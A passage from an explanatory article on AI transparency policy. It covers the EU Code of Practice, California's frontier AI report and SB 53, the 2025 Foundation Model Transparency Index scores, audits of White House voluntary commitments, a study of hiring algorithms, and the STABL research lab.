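The main difference is who can read the answers. Companies that build on a model receive the parts they need to understand its abilities and limits. The EU's AI Office and national regulators can see more on request, including the figures for computing and energy. The public has no right to see the form. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of it, so a company could meet every commitment in the chapter and still score badly on the Index.

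Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the duties it covers mandatory. In August 2025, the Commission and the member states endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and developers that don't sign must show compliance some other way. The Act gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The Act's exemption for free and open-source models covers this documentation.

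### California's report and SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on what California should do instead. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared on June 17, 2025. Bommasani and Scott Singer of Carnegie were lead writers, and Bommasani is the first listed author.

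The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about how they acquire data, keep models safe and secure, test them before release, and track their effects afterward. It also called for protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. It advised against relying on a developer's size to decide which companies a law should cover. It described training compute as the best available measure of cost, preferably combined with other measures.

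Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Recommendation in the report | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model |
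| Report incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted for employees who work on serious risks |
| Disclose how developers acquire data | Left out |
| Protect independent testers | Left out |
| Don't rely on a developer's size | Partly followed: compute decides who is covered, but revenue decides who has the heaviest duties |

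Bommasani and colleagues had proposed the protection for testers in a policy brief that February, listed by Stanford HAI. SB 53's frameworks and model reports are public, unlike the EU's form, though companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Incident reports go to the state and stay confidential.

### How much influence the evidence supports

Bommasani has said that the California report led to the first US laws on frontier AI. There is good evidence for this in the case of SB 53. When the bill was introduced in early 2025, it contained whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the disclosure and incident rules and announced that he had based them on the working group's recommendations.

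Wiener's first bill had already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The report probably contributed by making a lighter version acceptable to the governor who had vetoed that bill.

The claim is weaker for New York, whose legislature passed the RAISE Act, on the same subject, days before the final California report came out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, so any influence from the report came mostly through that law. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal them.

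The Index team has similarly claimed that the EU AI Act and the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act incorporate its work. The Index seems unlikely to have played a large role in the EU law, because Parliament adopted its draft four months before the first Index appeared, and the disclosures in the final Act largely match that draft. The Code is better evidence of Bommasani's influence because he helped write it, but its drafters had to work from lists of information already in the Act.

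Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the American bill in December 2023, two months after the first Index. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers must disclose about their training data and how their models work. The bill's timing and subject make it plausible that the Index influenced it, and nothing in the EU case makes that less likely. The bill never reached a vote and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

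## The 2025 Index and the work of 2026

The third edition of the Index came out on December 9, 2025. The team kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. The average score fell from 58 to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented this as a general decline in transparency, with a brief caution about the new criteria.

### Stricter questions

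The old capabilities indicator gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Phrases as broad as "text generation" could count, and Wan and colleagues thought such answers were useless to readers. A company must now list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in post-training, the stage when a developer refines a model already trained on broad data. Seven of the 13 companies did so.

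The average score on the capabilities indicators fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. One reason is a new indicator, which no company satisfied, on how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. This overlap matters because a model can do well on a test simply because it has seen the questions before.

Some points became easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. A company that lacks an energy figure because its cloud supplier holds it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. The new indicators also cover synthetic data, the cost of building the model, government contracts and protection for whistleblowers.

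### Fewer volunteers, and an AI agent

Seven of the 23 companies the team contacted sent reports, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although companies of that kind scored best.

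The team compiled reports for six more companies from public documents, as it had in 2023. This time it also ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, which could make up to ten searches per indicator on the company's sites. On average, the agent found additional information for 13 indicators per company and missed information for eight. It did best on downstream indicators, where the relevant policies are scattered over many pages. The human searchers did better on upstream indicators, where the answer is usually deep in a long technical document.

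The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check everything, and they decided all the scores. Its results for Anthropic, its maker, were close to the average (it found extra information for 13 indicators and missed something for nine), so there is no sign of bias toward the company.

This comparison casts some doubt on the 2023 scores, which relied on human searchers alone. If those searchers missed as much, some companies scored too low, as EleutherAI argued about BLOOMZ. But Wan and colleagues don't report how much of the extra information the agent found earned a point.

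All 13 companies could respond to their draft scores. Their corrections and additions raised the scores by an average of 9.7 points, compared with 1.25 in 2023.

### The scores of December 2025

| Company | Model | Who compiled the report | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 75 | 66 |
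| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Index team | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | – | 14 |
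| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | – | 14 |

The mean was 40.69. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three at the top, averaging 78, seven in the middle, averaging 36, and three at the bottom, averaging 15. The weakest subjects were:

- **Properties of the training data**, such as its size and languages: 15%
- **Usage data**, such as how many people use the model and where: 25%
- **Computing**, including energy and emissions: 26%
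- **Impact**, such as which products and customers rely on the model: 29%
- **Acquisition of training data:** 31%

Ten of the 13 companies published nothing about the energy use, water use or carbon emissions of training. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Google argued that figures for training compute, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary.

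IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data well enough for others to replicate the data and to give outsiders such as auditors access to it. Nearly all of its answers follow the format of the sample answers that the team sent out. EleutherAI had warned in 2023 that a company could win by assigning people to work on the form. IBM clearly did put work into the form, but giving auditors access to training data goes well beyond paperwork.

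Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much each company values it, rather than on pressures common to the industry. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because the developers whose models probably used the most computing disclosed the least about it. Only IBM and Writer said what their models cost. IBM gave a figure of $10 million for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, and Writer gave $7 million to $8 million for its model. A company with a $10 million model has less to lose by publishing its methods than one whose business depends on a far more expensive model.

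### Patterns among 13 companies

With so few companies, one outlier can create a pattern. Recalculating the averages without IBM shows which differences depend on it.

| Group | Average | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Open model (5 companies) | 50 | 39 |
| Closed model (8) | 35 | 35 |
| Sells mainly to businesses (4) | 68 | 59 |
| Other business models (9) | 29 | 29 |
| Signed the EU Code of Practice (8, including xAI, which signed in part) | 45 | 38 |
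| Did not sign (5) | 34 | 34 |

Open developers' lead shrinks from 15 points to 4. IBM and AI21 Labs are very transparent, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, average only 30. Releasing a model's weights is therefore a poor predictor of what else a company will disclose.

The gap between Code signatories and other companies also shrinks to 4 points. The Code can't have caused the remaining gap, because companies had already prepared their reports when it came out.

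The lead of business-focused companies holds up much better. All four wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score, but they average 68 points, against 36 for Google, OpenAI and Meta, which also wrote their own. This is probably because business customers take on some of the risk when they build on a model, so they ask for this information. AI21 told customers that its 2024 score distinguished it from competitors. Amazon is the exception, with only 39 points.

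### How much did transparency fall?

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company scored that year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the average score comes from scoring different companies. The five companies or groups scored in 2024 but not in 2025 had averaged 62.6, and they included the makers of StarCoder, who had come first. The four newcomers averaged 21.5.

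Of the nine companies scored in both years, Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral accounts for 37 of the 55 points that the nine lost between them. The lack of company reports probably explains part of this, since those reports can include unpublished information. But Mistral had also switched its flagship from an open model to a closed one, so part of its lower score reflects an actual drop in transparency.

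The other seven companies' scores changed little overall because large gains and losses mostly offset each other. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five all lost points, with Meta down 29 and OpenAI down 14.

It is hard to tell how much of these losses comes from the stricter questions. The cleanest test would be to count the points that the nine companies earned on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues compared disclosures on these indicators but published examples rather than a count. Their paper does show that companies kept back information about new models that they had given for older ones:

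- AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped disclosing training compute, energy use and emissions.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3. It also gave much less detail on how it enforces its usage policy.
- Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips for Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number, and it published no technical report.

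These examples and the drop in participation are good evidence that several prominent companies became less open, but they don't support the claim of a 17-point fall across the industry.

Wan and colleagues expected scores on training data to rise in 2026 because the AI Act requires a public summary of that data. They had matched the new indicators to the EU's template for the summary so that they could detect a change in the next edition. In late July 2026, Bommasani and colleagues still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest on the Index's website.

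### Promises to the White House

Bommasani also helped apply the Index's method to promises companies had made to the US government. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and labeling AI-generated content. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024.

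The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had only five months to act on the commitments. OpenAI scored just 35 on the 2025 Index, but the two studies measure different things. The commitments deal largely with testing, security and safety research, and leave out training data and computing, the areas where OpenAI discloses least.

The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because only one of the eight commitments, a different one, required public reporting. The commitment to protect weights also made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their measures against theft, some for the first time in response to the Index.

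The scores therefore leave the question in the paper's title open, but they show that the public had no way to answer it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence, apply only to the companies they suit, and require a public report, for example after six months.

### Hiring by the same algorithm

In May 2026 Bommasani returned to the 2021 report's concern about many organizations relying on the same system, this time in hiring. Google received more than 3 million applications for about 20,000 jobs in 2024, according to Stanford University (2026), and many employers now buy screening software from the same few vendors. If that software rates an applicant poorly, one employer after another could reject them.

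*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. The paper checks each position for adverse impact, the US legal term for a selection process that passes one group much less often than another. The usual rule of thumb is a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's. Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against their group. The figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%.

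*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the first figure correctly, but its headline claims that bias tainted over 25% of Black applicants. The figure counts applications rather than people, and it includes applications that passed the screening. Adverse impact can lead to legal scrutiny, but it does not by itself prove that an employer discriminated illegally.

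The algorithms always give the same result for the same input, so the researchers could also calculate how each applicant would have done at every position. They found that people would need to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them. This is direct evidence of what happens to people, which the Index can't provide because it measures disclosure. The evidence comes from a single vendor, however, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* that vendors are now building new tools on language models and agents, whose effects remain unclear.

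### STABL

On November 10, 2026, Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Kapoor had worked on all three editions of the Index, and Narayanan sits on its advisory board. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, state four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
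- The speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than the speed at which AI improves.
- Existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
- Managing the risks requires many defenses. Alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, is only one of them. Society's resilience is the most neglected and should become central.

The founders contrast this with two other views. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome whatever slows it down. Others treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to adapt to them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. STABL wants to ask how trials could become faster, for instance through computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change.

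One weakness in this argument is that the bottlenecks in the medical example, such as regulatory approval for new drugs, delay benefits but not harms such as cyberattacks. Someone could agree that institutions change slowly and still want to slow AI down, because the harms might arrive before the defenses. STABL responds by working on resilience, partly because its founders expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This is consistent with the 2024 paper on open models, which emphasized how well society could defend itself.

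STABL plans to measure specific benefits and harms of AI, study its effects on labor markets, and propose ways to reform institutions. It also wants to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of this progress use tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced quickly, and that performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. In the first results from their CRUX project, which tests AI agents on long, messy tasks, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading agents produced.

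That result dates from July 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. It also doesn't show how much AI already speeds up research. An agent that can't write an acceptable paper on its own could still save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments, tasks where success is often easy to check. STABL plans to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.
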